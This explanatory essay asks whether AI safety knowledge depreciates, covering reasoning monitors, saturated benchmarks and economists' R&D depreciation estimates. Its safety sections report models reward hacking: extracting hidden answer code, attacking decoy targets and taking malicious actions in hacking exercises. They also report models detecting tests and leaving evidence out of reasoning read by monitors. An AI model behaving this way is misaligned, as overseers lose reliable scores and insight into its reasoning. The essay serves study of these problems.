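Part of the explanation is the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token information passes through a fixed number of layers, from earlier to later. A result computed in a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes something down and reads it back. If a problem needs several hundred steps, each depending on the one before, a model with 60 layers cannot complete them while producing a single token, so it has to use its own text as working memory. Korbak and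 colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. Models also tend to think out loud on easier problems where they do not need to, and this propensity is useful to a monitor but less dependable.

The reasoning text must also be readable and reasonably candid, which depends on training. Models learn to write from human text, so by default their reasoning resembles human language. During reinforcement learning, developers mostly reward the final answer rather than the reasoning, so the reasoning can contain things that training would discourage in an answer. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward.

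Earlier systems did not offer this opportunity to monitor written reasoning. AlphaGo wrote none. A chat model would write some if asked, but its training had pushed that text, like everything else it wrote, to look helpful and harmless. Knowledge of how to monitor written reasoning is therefore specific to the present paradigm. The shift to reasoning agents is unusual among technological changes because it created a safety method before making any old one useless.

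Korbak and colleagues describe several developments that could end the usefulness of monitoring a model's written reasoning. With enough reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, the reasoning may drift away from readable English. Developers might reward reasoning for being short or looking acceptable, which would make it a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer. Training answers to look good to human raters may also change the reasoning indirectly, since the same network writes both. Or developers might adopt an architecture that reasons in numbers internally, without writing its reasoning down.

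Other researchers tried to prepare for these changes. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two easy-to-run measurements of written reasoning. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) examines what it would take to argue from written reasoning that a system is safe enough to use. Such an argument requires future systems to remain language models with readable reasoning, unless someone trains another model to translate reasoning that people cannot read. It also requires evidence that the system could not cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down.

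Monitoring models by reading their reasoning was already losing some of its value by September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model's reasoning is less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, a second model reads the reasoning and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. Astra's reasoning was often shorter and left out the evidence the monitor needed, and sometimes it was almost empty. Most of the difference disappeared when the two models reasoned at greater length. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when told to.

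Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer. Korbak and colleagues had foreseen this limitation of monitoring: as models can do more complex reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks force them to think out loud. OpenAI is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the written reasoning. If so, monitoring can become less useful as models improve, even without a new architecture or a careless training decision.

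As Gizmodo pointed out, Jakub Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers co-wrote the 2025 warning. OpenAI still relies on written reasoning, alongside records of the model's actions, but less than two years after the first reasoning models, it says it needs auditing methods that go beyond written reasoning. Some of this work will probably last longer. For example, researchers can compare what a monitor catches with and without access to the reasoning, and the same comparison would be a sensible way to evaluate any other source of evidence, including activations.

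### Tests that are too easy

A measurement can become obsolete even when the thing it measures still matters. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a suite of software tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is different from how long the model can keep running.

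According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and an entire day. METR records how often a model succeeds at each and fits a curve. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. This works well when h is somewhere in the middle of the suite, so that the model nearly always completes some tasks and nearly always fails others. METR could still estimate the horizon of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

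The calculation becomes unreliable when the horizon is much longer than the longest task. If β = 1, a model with a horizon of 135 hours should succeed 94% of the time on a task that takes a person eight hours, and a model with a horizon of 270 hours should succeed 97% of the time. On 20 such tasks, the weaker model would fail about one on average and the stronger about half of one. A single unlucky run or badly written task could change the estimate by more than the difference between the models. By mid-2026, some of METR's estimates had reached this range, which METR considers unreliable.

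The method behind the suite still works. Researchers can time skilled people, test models on the same tasks and fit the same curve, but they need longer tasks, which are expensive because somebody has to do each one to find out how long it takes. To put a horizon of 270 hours in the middle of a suite, they would need tasks that take a person many weeks. Keeping the measurement useful therefore costs more as models improve.

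OpenAI's system card for Astra has more examples of the same problem. The company had already introduced harder safety tests, based on difficult conversations with real users, because recent models did so well on its standard ones. It has also retired two tests of whether agents follow malicious instructions planted in material they read, since recent models nearly always pass. A related test, of whether users can override a developer's instructions, first appeared in the system card for GPT-5.6. Astra, the next major model, scored 99.99% on it. OpenAI also says that HealthBench, a test of medical answers little more than a year old, now barely distinguishes between the best models.

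Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research examined Astra before its release and found that the model's reasoning mentioned this possibility in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Harder tasks would not fix this, because a model that behaves well only when tested could pass a test of any difficulty. Researchers would need tests that more closely resemble real use, or ways to observe real use itself.

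The 2017 gridworlds lasted better than many of these suites, in part because they test for unsafe behavior rather than capability. A grid with a box in the way shows whether an agent takes an unsafe shortcut when one is available, which can be worth checking in any new system. A suite of tasks with a fixed range of difficulty measures how capable a model is, so it stops working when models become too good at the tasks.

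### The return of reward hacking

Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards has made an older body of safety research useful again. In the 2010s, researchers collected cases of game-playing agents earning points in unintended ways, such as a boat-racing agent that kept collecting points instead of finishing the race. Chat models had a milder form of the problem because, as Korbak and colleagues note, nearly all the training pressure on them came from data that people had written or rated. A person rating answers may be misled by flattery, but will usually reject a program that copied the expected output from a hidden file, which an automatic test might accept.

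When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate of the model's abilities depended almost entirely on how it scored attempts where it detected cheating. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup.

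| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating attempts as failures may underestimate a model's abilities, because the model might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model. To judge the risk from Sol, METR had to rely instead on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

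"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) addressed a similar difficulty with a performance function hidden from the agent, and OpenAI now uses the same idea on a much larger scale. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and placed easier targets in the surrounding infrastructure. A well-behaved model should leave these targets alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, run at its highest reasoning setting and without OpenAI's product safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems honestly.

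Astra's training had penalised cheating in other tasks, but OpenAI had not built training environments around this kind of cheating. This suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of forbidden tricks. The UK's AI Security Institute found a limit to that generalisation in its own simulated hacking exercises, where Astra apparently still needed written instructions for a rule that a person would take for granted. It took malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed, compared with 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

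Researchers can now check for reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that this can catch more misbehaviour than watching only the model's actions. If models write down less of their reasoning, detecting reward hacking will become harder again.

### Knowledge that regains its value

| Line of work | Problem | Concept | Method | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
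| Refusal training | More serious, because agents can act | Extended from words to actions | Carries over in part; developers add agent tasks | AgentHarm still in use; chat-only tests overstate safety |
| Interpretability | Still open | Harmful intent as a direction in the activations still useful | Linear probes still in use; sparse autoencoders less valued | Comparison with simple methods exposed weaknesses |
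| Written reasoning | Still open | New with reasoning models | Works less well on the newest model | First tests date from 2025 |
| Measuring capability | Still open | Time horizon still useful | Still valid, but needs longer tasks | METR's suite at its ceiling |
| Reward hacking | More serious than for chat models | Gap between score and intent useful again | Penalties for cheating help in some tests | Scores depend on how testers count cheating |

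Problems and concepts again held up better than methods. The clearest difference from the change around 2020 is that some measurements became obsolete within a single generation of models. This happened because the models improved, and it would have happened even if developers had kept building the same kind of system. A depreciation rate for safety research would therefore have to include losses from ordinary progress as well as from paradigm changes.

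Reward hacking poses a different difficulty for any such rate. Preference learning had already shown that a method can become more valuable than it was at the start. Work on reward hacking became less central when chat models took over and more central again when reinforcement learning returned. Suppose, with invented figures, that the useful value of this work was 100 in 2017, 40 in 2022 and 80 in 2026. Someone estimating the depreciation rate in 2022 would have calculated

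δ = ln(100/40) / 5 = 0.18 per year

and predicted a value of about 19 for 2026, less than a quarter of the true figure. An estimate over the whole nine years gives δ = 0.025. From 2022 to 2026 alone, the rate is −0.17, which means that the knowledge gained value as it aged. No constant rate fits all three dates, because the work's usefulness depended on which kind of system was dominant, and its age had little to do with it.

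Some of the research that reasoning agents have made less useful may become useful again. In 2022 a researcher could reasonably have considered much of the work on game-playing agents obsolete, but some of it became relevant again when reinforcement learning came back.

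## How do economists measure the rate at which R&D loses value, and what do they find?

Economists can't measure how fast R&D loses value by comparing new and second-hand prices, as they can for lorries, because firms do most of their R&D for their own use and seldom sell the results. Li and Hall (2016), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, add that research loses value to its owner because competitors copy it or somebody invents something better, not because it wears out. Both causes depend on what other firms do, so the rate can differ between industries and change over time. Most estimates measure only the loss to the owner, known as private depreciation.

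Economists infer the rate at which R&D loses value from indirect evidence, and each method needs an assumption about something else they can't observe. They can't measure the rate by comparing a firm's profits with its research spending in each earlier year because, as Hall explains, that spending changes too little from year to year. If a firm spends about $10 million every year, nobody can tell whether this year's profit comes from last year's research or from research it did five years ago.

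### Patent renewals

In many countries, the owner of a patent must pay a regular fee to keep it in force. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, reasoned that an owner will pay as long as the year's revenue from the patent at least covers the fee. Suppose the revenue starts at v and shrinks at a continuous rate δ, while the fee starts at c and grows at a rate f. The owner renews in year t if

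v·e^(−δt) ≥ c·e^(ft).

Patents with low revenues lapse first. Pakes and Schankerman assumed that initial revenues follow a Pareto distribution, in which most patents earn little and a few earn a great deal. The logarithm of the share of patents still in force then falls every year by

β × (δ + f),

where β describes how unequal the revenues are. Data from one country cannot separate β from δ, because patents may lapse quickly either when revenues shrink fast or when many patents earned next to nothing from the start. But the fees rose at different rates in different countries, from 8.5% a year in the Netherlands to 14.3% in Switzerland. Comparing countries shows how much faster patents lapse when fees rise faster. This gives β, and δ follows.

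They used renewal data from the 1930s for the Netherlands, Switzerland, France and the United Kingdom, and estimated β at 0.57 and δ at 0.25 (95% confidence interval for δ, 0.18 to 0.36). At these values, the share of patents still in force falls by about 17% a year in the Netherlands and 20% in Switzerland, and the revenue from a patent halves in 2.8 years. Earlier economists had assumed values of δ between 0.04 and 0.10, largely by analogy with machinery.

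*Econometric Evidence on the R&D Depreciation Rate* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2017) lists later patent renewal studies, whose estimates of the depreciation rate range from 2% to 27%. One difficulty with these studies is that a renewal shows what legal protection is worth to the owner, and an invention can stay valuable after its patent lapses. In the paper's own data, inventors estimated that 54% of the inventions with lapsed patents were each still worth more than 100,000 Australian dollars.

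### Output and share prices

Hall tried two other methods on data from 1974 to 2003 for the same group of American manufacturers. One uses a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to its labour, its physical capital and its stock of past R&D. This method gives an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the R&D stock rises by 1%.

Economists cannot work out the depreciation rate from the elasticity alone. For example, an invented firm has an elasticity of 0.1, spends 5% of its sales on R&D and increases this spending by 5% a year. Its R&D stock is roughly this year's spending divided by (d + 0.05), where d is the yearly depreciation rate. If d is 15%, the stock equals 25% of sales, and an extra dollar of it brings in 40 cents a year, or 25 cents after depreciation. If d is 30%, the stock equals 14% of sales, and an extra dollar brings in 70 cents, or 40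 cents after depreciation. The firm's accounts are the same in both cases, so economists cannot tell from them whether its research lasts long and earns a moderate return or loses value quickly and earns a high one.

Hall therefore assumed that firms hold R&D and physical capital in the proportions that minimize their costs. R&D that loses value quickly is expensive to maintain, so a firm will hold a lot of it only if it contributes a lot to output. In her data, R&D contributed so little relative to the amount firms held that the implied depreciation rate was close to zero or negative. It was −2% for chemicals and −11% for drugs and medical instruments, which would mean research gained value as it aged. Hall suggests that firms in the 1970s and early 1980s expected R&D to become more productive and invested ahead of the gains. If so, they did not hold the proportions her method assumes.

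The other method uses share prices, which reflect the profits investors expect. Hall estimated how much a dollar of R&D stock adds to a firm's market value by comparing firms' market values with their physical assets and R&D stocks. She calculated the R&D stocks using the usual 15% depreciation rate. If investors value a dollar of this stock at only 50 cents, one explanation is that research loses value faster than 15% a year and the true stock is half the calculated one. If spending grows by 5% a year, the calculated stock is five times this year's spending. The true stock would then be two and a half times this year's spending, which corresponds to a depreciation rate of 35%.

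The market-value method gave rates of 20% to 40%, depending on the period. Rates by industry ranged from 15% for drugs and medical instruments to 36% for electrical equipment. These figures are more plausible than negative ones, but they depend on investor sentiment. Investors valued a dollar of R&D stock at about 50 cents in the mid-1970s and later at about $1.20, which would imply a rate of only 12% in the example above. Research is unlikely to have started lasting so much longer within a few years.

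Hall applied both methods to the same firms and years, so the gap between −11% and 15% for drugs has to come from the methods' assumptions.

### Inferring the rate from what firms spend

Li and Hall's own method models a firm deciding how much to spend on R&D this year. The firm pays at once, but the extra profit begins only after a lag and then shrinks by a fixed share every year. The firm should increase its spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to the present value of its future profits. If its research loses value quickly, it reaches that point at a lower level of spending, so its actual spending is a clue to the depreciation rate it expects.

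Li and Hall assume that each further dollar adds less profit than the one before:

I(R) = m × (1 − e^(−R/θ)).

R is this year's R&D spending, I(R) is the profit it adds as a share of sales, and m is the most it could ever add. θ sets the scale, so that a firm gets 63% of the maximum by spending θ and 86% by spending twice as much. The firm has spent the right amount when

I′(R) × q × (1 + s)^L / [(1 + r)^(L−1) × (r + d − s + sd)] = 1.

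Here I′(R) is what one more dollar adds to the profit share, q is this year's sales, s is the yearly growth of sales, L is the lag in years, r is the return the firm requires and d is the yearly depreciation rate. The last bracket comes from adding up the profits of all future years, each worth (1 + s)(1 − d)/(1 + r) times the one before.

Li and Hall set the lag at two years, consistent with the 1.2 to 2.5 years that Pakes and Schankerman had found and the average of 1.94 years in a 2010 survey of 6,381 American firms. They set both r and m at 8.9%, the average return on all assets of American non-financial corporations over the period, because in equilibrium R&D should earn the same return as any other asset. Sales and R&D spending are in the data, so only d and θ were unknown. They chose the values for which the equation came closest to holding over about 20 years.

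Suppose an industry has sales of $1,000 million, growing by 5% a year, with θ at $50 million, a return of 8.9% and a two-year lag. Its firms should spend $111 million on R&D if research loses 15% of its value a year, but only $81 million if it loses 30%. An economist who saw them spend $81 million would conclude that the rate was 30%.

Li and Hall estimated the rates from two datasets. One covers publicly traded companies from 1989 to 2008, and the other comes from US government surveys for 1987 to 2007, which include much smaller firms. The half-lives below are ln 0.5 / ln(1 − d), where d is the depreciation rate.

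| Industry | Listed companies: yearly rate | Half-life (years) | Government data: yearly rate | Half-life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripheral equipment | 53.5% | 0.9 | 36.3% | 1.5 |
| Software | 35.0% | 1.6 | 30.8% | 1.9 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 15.1% | 4.2 | 11.2% | 5.8 |
| Semiconductors | 29.3% | 2.0 | 22.6% | 2.7 |
| Aerospace | 88.0% | 0.3 | 33.9% | 1.7 |
| Communication equipment | 30.8% | 1.9 | 19.2% | 3.3 |
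| Computer system design | 31.4% | 1.8 | 48.9% | 1.0 |
| Motor vehicles and parts | 56.0% | 0.8 | 73.3% | 0.5 |
| Navigational, measuring, medical and control instruments | 47.2% | 1.1 | 32.9% | 1.7 |
| Scientific research and development | 32.6% | 1.8 | 29.5% | 2.0 |

Nearly all of these rates are above the conventional 15%. Research holds its value longest in pharmaceuticals, and Li and Hall attribute this to strong patents and high barriers to new competitors. R&D in software, the industry closest to AI, loses about a third of its value every year.

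Li and Hall also estimated the rates over successive five-year periods. The software rate fell between 1995 and the early 2000s, and they connect this with the spread of Windows computers with Intel chips, which gave programmers a more stable platform to build on. This would fit the idea that research lasts longer while the underlying technology stays the same. However, each estimate uses only five data points, and the model assumes that innovation is incremental, so it was not built to measure what happens when a new technology replaces an old one.

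### How an assumption changed the rate for cars

The car industry's rates in the table are surprisingly high. The higher one implies a half-life of about six months, which is hard to reconcile with an industry that sells the same model for years. (That rate is 74.3% in the text of the 2016 paper, but 73.3% in its table and in Li and Hall's 2017 revision.)

Li and Hall doubted the 8.9% return they had assumed. American carmakers had negative returns during the period, so 8.9% was far too high for them. When Li and Hall assumed 1% instead, the estimated depreciation rates for cars fell to 11.0% with the data from listed companies and 11.9% with the government data, and the half-lives rose to more than five years. In aerospace, where a government report had put profit margins at about 1%, the rates fell from 88.0% to 15.9% with the company data and from 33.9% to 6.3% with the government data.

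The invented industry above shows why. Its firms spend $81 million, which implies a depreciation rate of 30% if the return is 8.9%. If r and m are both 1% and everything else stays the same, each dollar of research adds much less profit in any one year. Spending $81 million then makes sense only if the profits last much longer, so the implied rate drops to 8%. If the assumed return is too high, actual profits fall short of it, and the shortfall shows up in the estimate as faster depreciation.

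The standard error of the 73.3% estimate is only 2.9 percentage points, yet changing the assumed return moved the estimate by 61 points. Standard errors measure how well the equation fits the data, and don't include uncertainty about the assumptions. The assumed return also affected a comparison with Japan. In 2016 Li and Hall estimated a rate of 20.2% for Japanese transport equipment, using a return of 6%, and concluded that Japanese carmakers had a clear technological edge. Their revision adds an estimate using a return of 1%, which puts the Japanese rate only slightly below the American one.

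The estimates for software, pharmaceuticals, semiconductors and communication equipment vary much less with the assumed return. The lag matters little in most industries, and removing it changes the software rate from 30.8% to 28.8%. It is therefore reasonable to trust the software figure more than the one for cars, though it still depends on the model.

### Asking inventors what they earned

De Rassenfosse and Jaffe avoided much of this guesswork by using reported revenues. In 2007 the Melbourne Institute surveyed Australian inventors who had applied for patents between 1986 and 2005. It asked how much each invention had earned from sales and from licences, and what price they would sell it for at the time. The analysis covers 2,259 inventions.

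De Rassenfosse and Jaffe counted 30% of sales as profit and took the selling price as the value still to come. The share of an invention's value that remains is then

P / (P + 0.3S + F),

where P is the selling price, S is sales so far and F is licence income so far. An invention with $1 million in sales, $100,000 in licence income and a price of $600,000 has 60% of its value left. If it is ten years old, it has lost value at about 5% a year. A regression across inventions of different ages gives the average rate.

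In the 2017 paper, R&D lost 8% to 9% of its value a year for the first two years and 1% to 5% a year after that. The published version, *Econometric evidence on the depreciation of innovations* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2018), gives a range of 2% to 7% a year, or a half-life of roughly 10 to 35 years. Inventions that received a patent lost value 1 to 2 percentage points more slowly than those whose applications failed. In the 2017 paper, this difference appeared only where the owners trusted the patent to prevent copying.

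The revenues were the inventors' own estimates, given in broad bands, and the value still to come was only an asking price. People tend to overvalue what they own, especially if they made it themselves. By these estimates, the median invention had 77% of its value left, even though the average age was almost nine years. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe calculated that if inventors overstated future value by 50%, the true rate in their preferred models would be 2.6% to 3.7%, which is still low, but they could not put a limit on how far inventors exaggerate. For inventions between five and twelve years old, the rate was about 3% or 5%, depending on the statistical method.

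### Why the estimates are so far apart

Research by software firms in Li and Hall's data loses half its value in less than two years, while research by Australian inventors takes ten years or more. The difference in countries probably explains little of this gap, since the two studies measured different things.

Li and Hall started from everything an industry spends on R&D, including failed projects, whereas de Rassenfosse and Jaffe started from inventions that someone considered worth a patent application. If nine projects out of ten earn nothing and the tenth earns steadily for 20 years, a survey of patented inventions will mostly pick up the tenth. A model based on the assumption that all ten earn a normal return may instead treat the missing profits as depreciation. De Rassenfosse and Jaffe's Australian sample also contained many inventions by individuals and public research organisations.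 Private companies' inventions lost value about one percentage point faster, which they attribute to competition.

The errors also tend to push the two estimates apart. Li and Hall's rate is too high if an industry earns less than they assumed, and de Rassenfosse and Jaffe's is too low if inventors ask too much for their inventions. The true rate of private depreciation may well lie between them, but neither study shows where.

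### The 15% convention and the surveys behind national accounts

The conventional 15% rate did not come from any of these methods. Other economists copied it from Griliches, who was still assuming at most 10% in 1980. According to Pakes and Schankerman, a footnote in his 1980 work reported a regression that implied 31%, and he did not explain the discrepancy. The earliest study that Li and Hall cite for the 15% benchmark is a 1984 paper by Griliches and Mairesse.

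The convention lasted partly because a wrong rate had little effect on the elasticity, which was what most researchers wanted to estimate. As the invented manufacturer above shows, a higher depreciation rate makes a firm's calculated R&D stock smaller by a constant factor, as long as its spending grows steadily. That doesn't change the elasticity, which compares percentage changes. Hall points out that the rate does matter for estimating the return on R&D. It matters just as much for estimating how much useful research is left.

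Statistical offices have also asked firms how long their research lasts. In a survey of about 35 firms that Leonore Wagner published in 1968, average answers ranged from 8 to 11 years, depending on the kind of product and research. Pakes and Schankerman used these answers to check their own estimate, which came from patents. Wagner had asked when research became "virtually obsolete". If that means its revenue has fallen to a tenth of its original level, a life of nine years implies a continuous rate of 0.26 a year, almost exactly their estimate. If it means a twentieth, the rate is 0.33. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on a threshold that Pakes and Schankerman chose themselves.

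The UK's Office for National Statistics surveyed 1,701 firms in 2011 and 2012 and found that R&D had a median life of six years, or ten when weighted by R&D spending. About 43% of firms responded, compared with 2.1% in a similar American survey in 2010, but the answers were unreliable. When the same person answered twice for the same company, the answers differed by 3.9 years on average, more than half the median life. The American survey found that most respondents could not answer such questions correctly.

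Even a reliable answer about how long R&D lasts would leave the rate uncertain, because the rate also depends on how the value declines. If research loses the same amount every year until it is worth nothing, a ten-year life means a loss of 10% of the original value a year. If it loses a constant share of its remaining value each year, it never reaches zero, so statisticians need a rule of thumb to convert a lifetime into a rate. Li and Hall equate a ten-year life with a loss of about 20% of the remaining value a year.

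National accounts need a depreciation rate for R&D because they count it as investment. When Li and Hall revised their paper in 2017, the UK used 16% for all industries. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, recommended assuming a ten-year life for R&D in countries without better information. Many members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used a rate close to the one this implies or to the traditional 15%. Li and Hall object that uniform rates imply the same pace of technological progress and degree of competition everywhere. The published version, Li and Hall (2020), again finds that rates differ between industries and are mostly above 15%.

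De Rassenfosse and Jaffe come to nearly the opposite conclusion. They found little difference between industries apart from pharmaceuticals, and they think this supports using a single rate. They do suggest, however, that statisticians consider a steeper loss in the first few years. In her slides on the depreciation problem, Hall also asks whether the rate for a whole economy should be lower than the private rate.

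## Is there a depreciation rate for AI safety knowledge?

Business depreciation rates don't directly apply to safety research because they measure private depreciation, the loss to the owner. The relevant measure for safety research is social depreciation, the fall in its usefulness to everyone. If one AI company copies another's method for making models refuse harmful requests, the company that developed the method may lose an advantage, but the method becomes more useful because it makes more systems safer.

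Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, imagines a new photographic film that is faster than the old one and costs $1 a roll to make. An inventor with a secure patent would charge a high price and sell 5,000 rolls. If the inventor lost the patent, anyone could make the film, and competition would bring the price down to $1. The inventor would lose all the extra profit, but photographers would buy 10,000 rolls.

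### What economists say about social depreciation

Griliches thought a firm's research lost its private value quickly, with little of it remaining private after about ten years. He expected its value to society to depreciate too, but more slowly. New products can make knowledge about older ones redundant, and much R&D replaces existing knowledge instead of adding to it.

Suppose a firm has spent $100 million developing a product, and a rival spends $50 million on an alternative that is 10% better. The rival may find this worthwhile because it can take over most of the first firm's profits. Total spending has risen by 50%, but useful knowledge by only 10%. An economist could add just $10 million to the stock of knowledge, or add all $50 million and write off $40 million of the original $100 million as depreciation.

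Some safety research also replaces earlier work. When a company retires a safety test because every new model passes it, and then develops a harder one, much of the effort goes into restoring a measurement the company used to have.

Griliches compared the private and social depreciation of the same research, so his argument doesn't limit how fast AI safety research can depreciate. Li and Hall estimated that software R&D lost about a third of its private value every year in the two decades up to 2007. Safety research could lose its usefulness even faster if AI systems now change more quickly than software did then.

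Publicly funded research may be a better comparison, since most of its benefits go to people other than those who do it. Griliches thought that R&D by NASA, the US Department of Agriculture and universities probably took longer to affect industrial productivity than firms' own research and lost value more slowly, but he found it hard to see where evidence for this would come from. In 2007 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis still relied on an assumed depreciation rate of 15% a year for government and non-profit R&D. This was lower than the rate it used for business, because more government and non-profit research is probably basic research. If basic research does last longer, the rate for safety research should depend on how much of it concerns general concepts rather than particular systems.

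### A guess from 2022

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) appears to contain the only explicit guess at a depreciation rate for safety research. The guess is an input to a model of when a funder should spend money to improve the chances that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, turns out well. In the model, spending adds to a stock of research that loses a constant share of its value every year. This stock is similar to the knowledge stock K because it discounts research that is no longer relevant, but it also includes skilled researchers and safe models.

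Their best guess is δ = 0.03, which means a half-life of 23 years. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.2, which correspond to half-lives of 69 and 3.5 years. After ten years, 74% of the research would still be useful if δ is 0.03, 90% if it is 0.01, and 14% if it is 0.2.

Cook, who made the estimates, asked how much of the research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. He guessed between 1% and 30%. If a share u of the research is still useful after T years, the depreciation rate is

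δ = −ln(u) / T.

Cook used T = 38 and gave 0.12 as the rate for both 1% and 30%. Over 38 years, 1% gives 0.12, but 30% gives 0.03. The period is also wrong, since 2022 to 2050 is only 28 years. The correct rates for 1% and 30% are 0.16 and 0.04 respectively, with half-lives of 4.2 and 16 years.

The best guess of 0.03 is therefore below the range that Cook's answers imply. At that rate, 43% of the research from 2022 would still be useful in 2050, but his upper figure was 30%. His guess matches the result for 30% over 38 years instead of 28, so that error may have influenced it. Alternatively, he assumed in his question that all safety research was about language models, and he may have chosen a lower rate because he expected other safety research, or researchers' skills, to last longer. For language-model research alone, an answer inside his range, such as 10%, gives a rate of 0.08 and a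 half-life of 8.4 years.

Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes" thinking about each parameter, "sometimes no more", and that Corlouer did not necessarily endorse his numbers. His depreciation rate includes research that people lose or forget, as well as research that becomes obsolete.

In an alternative version of the model, Cook guessed a much higher rate of 0.5 for direct work, such as applying safety ideas to current systems. That rate implies a half-life of 1.4 years. He wrote that 37% of this work would still be useful after a year, but his rate leaves 61% after one year and 37% after two.

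If different kinds of safety work lose value at such different rates, no constant rate can describe the whole field. Suppose half of this year's effort goes into research that depreciates at 0.03 and half into direct work that depreciates at 0.5. Together they lose value at a rate of 0.24 in the first year but only 0.035 in the tenth, because by then almost all the remaining value is in the research. Extrapolating the first-year rate would give an estimate of 9% of the value left after ten years, when 37% would actually remain.

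### Ages of cited papers

Citations are a public record of which earlier work researchers use. The evidence here comes from machine learning and natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI concerned with human language), two larger fields close to AI safety.

*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 71,500 NLP papers and found that 62% of the papers they cited had come out in the previous five years. Citations peaked one year after publication and then halved about every four years, which would be a depreciation rate of 0.17 a year. The share of citations going to work at least ten years old also fell, from about 30% in 2014 to 17.5% in 2021. The paper attributes this decline mainly to the rise of deep neural networks and later transformers, which is consistent with a new paradigm making older work less useful.

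*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compared 15 fields using about 300,000 preprints from 2013 to 2022. The average age of cited work fell from 10.9 to 7.6 years in machine learning and from 10.9 to 6.2 years in NLP. In the study of partial differential equations, a much more settled field, it rose from 14.9 to 17.2 years. Nguyen and Eger argue that citing recent work is a natural result of a field moving fast, not a sign that NLP researchers are biased against older work.

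A growing field will cite young papers even if old papers are as useful as ever, because most of its papers are new. Suppose the number of papers published each year grows at a continuous rate g, and researchers are equally likely to cite any existing paper. For every paper published this year, only e^(−gs) papers appeared s years ago, so citations to older papers are rarer in the same proportion. If papers also become less likely to be cited at a rate δ as they age, the average age of a cited paper is

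1 / (g + δ).

With g = 0.2 and δ = 0, the average is five years. Attributing this to depreciation would give a rate of 0.2, even though the papers had lost none of their value.

Nguyen and Eger report that submissions to the main NLP conference rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, which gives g = 0.18. With growth alone, the average cited paper would be 5.5 years old. They found an average of 6.2 years for 2022, which implies a δ of about −0.02, close to zero. In machine learning, the number of preprints rose from 696 to 13,754, so g = 0.33 and the average cited paper should be three years old. It was actually 7.6 years old, which would mean δ = −0.20.

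These negative rates are not credible estimates of depreciation. The growth figure for machine learning is probably too high, since some of the increase came from researchers posting more of their papers as preprints. The formula also assumes that growth has been steady and that researchers cite only their own field. But the calculation shows that young references are weak evidence that older research has become less useful.

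*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) disputes that growth explains the trend. It divides the average citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers and still finds a 10.4% decline in NLP, compared with 12.8% before this adjustment. However, the adjustment does not isolate the effect of growth. If a field grew steadily and its researchers never changed their citation habits, the average citation age would stay constant while the logarithm kept rising, so the adjusted figure would fall anyway.

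Wahle and colleagues' averages are also much higher than Singh and colleagues'. For NLP, they found an average citation age of 9.4 years in a different database, against 6.0 years in the earlier study. Line (1970) had already pointed out in *The 'Half-Life' of Periodical Literature* that different studies produced widely different half-lives.

Line distinguished apparent from real obsolescence and proposed a correction for the growth of the literature. Brookes (1970), in *The Growth, Utility, and Obsolescence of Scientific Periodical Literature*, called the correction questionable and impractical, and argued that researchers also had to allow for growth in the number of contributors. A growing field has more papers competing for citations, but also more authors to cite them.

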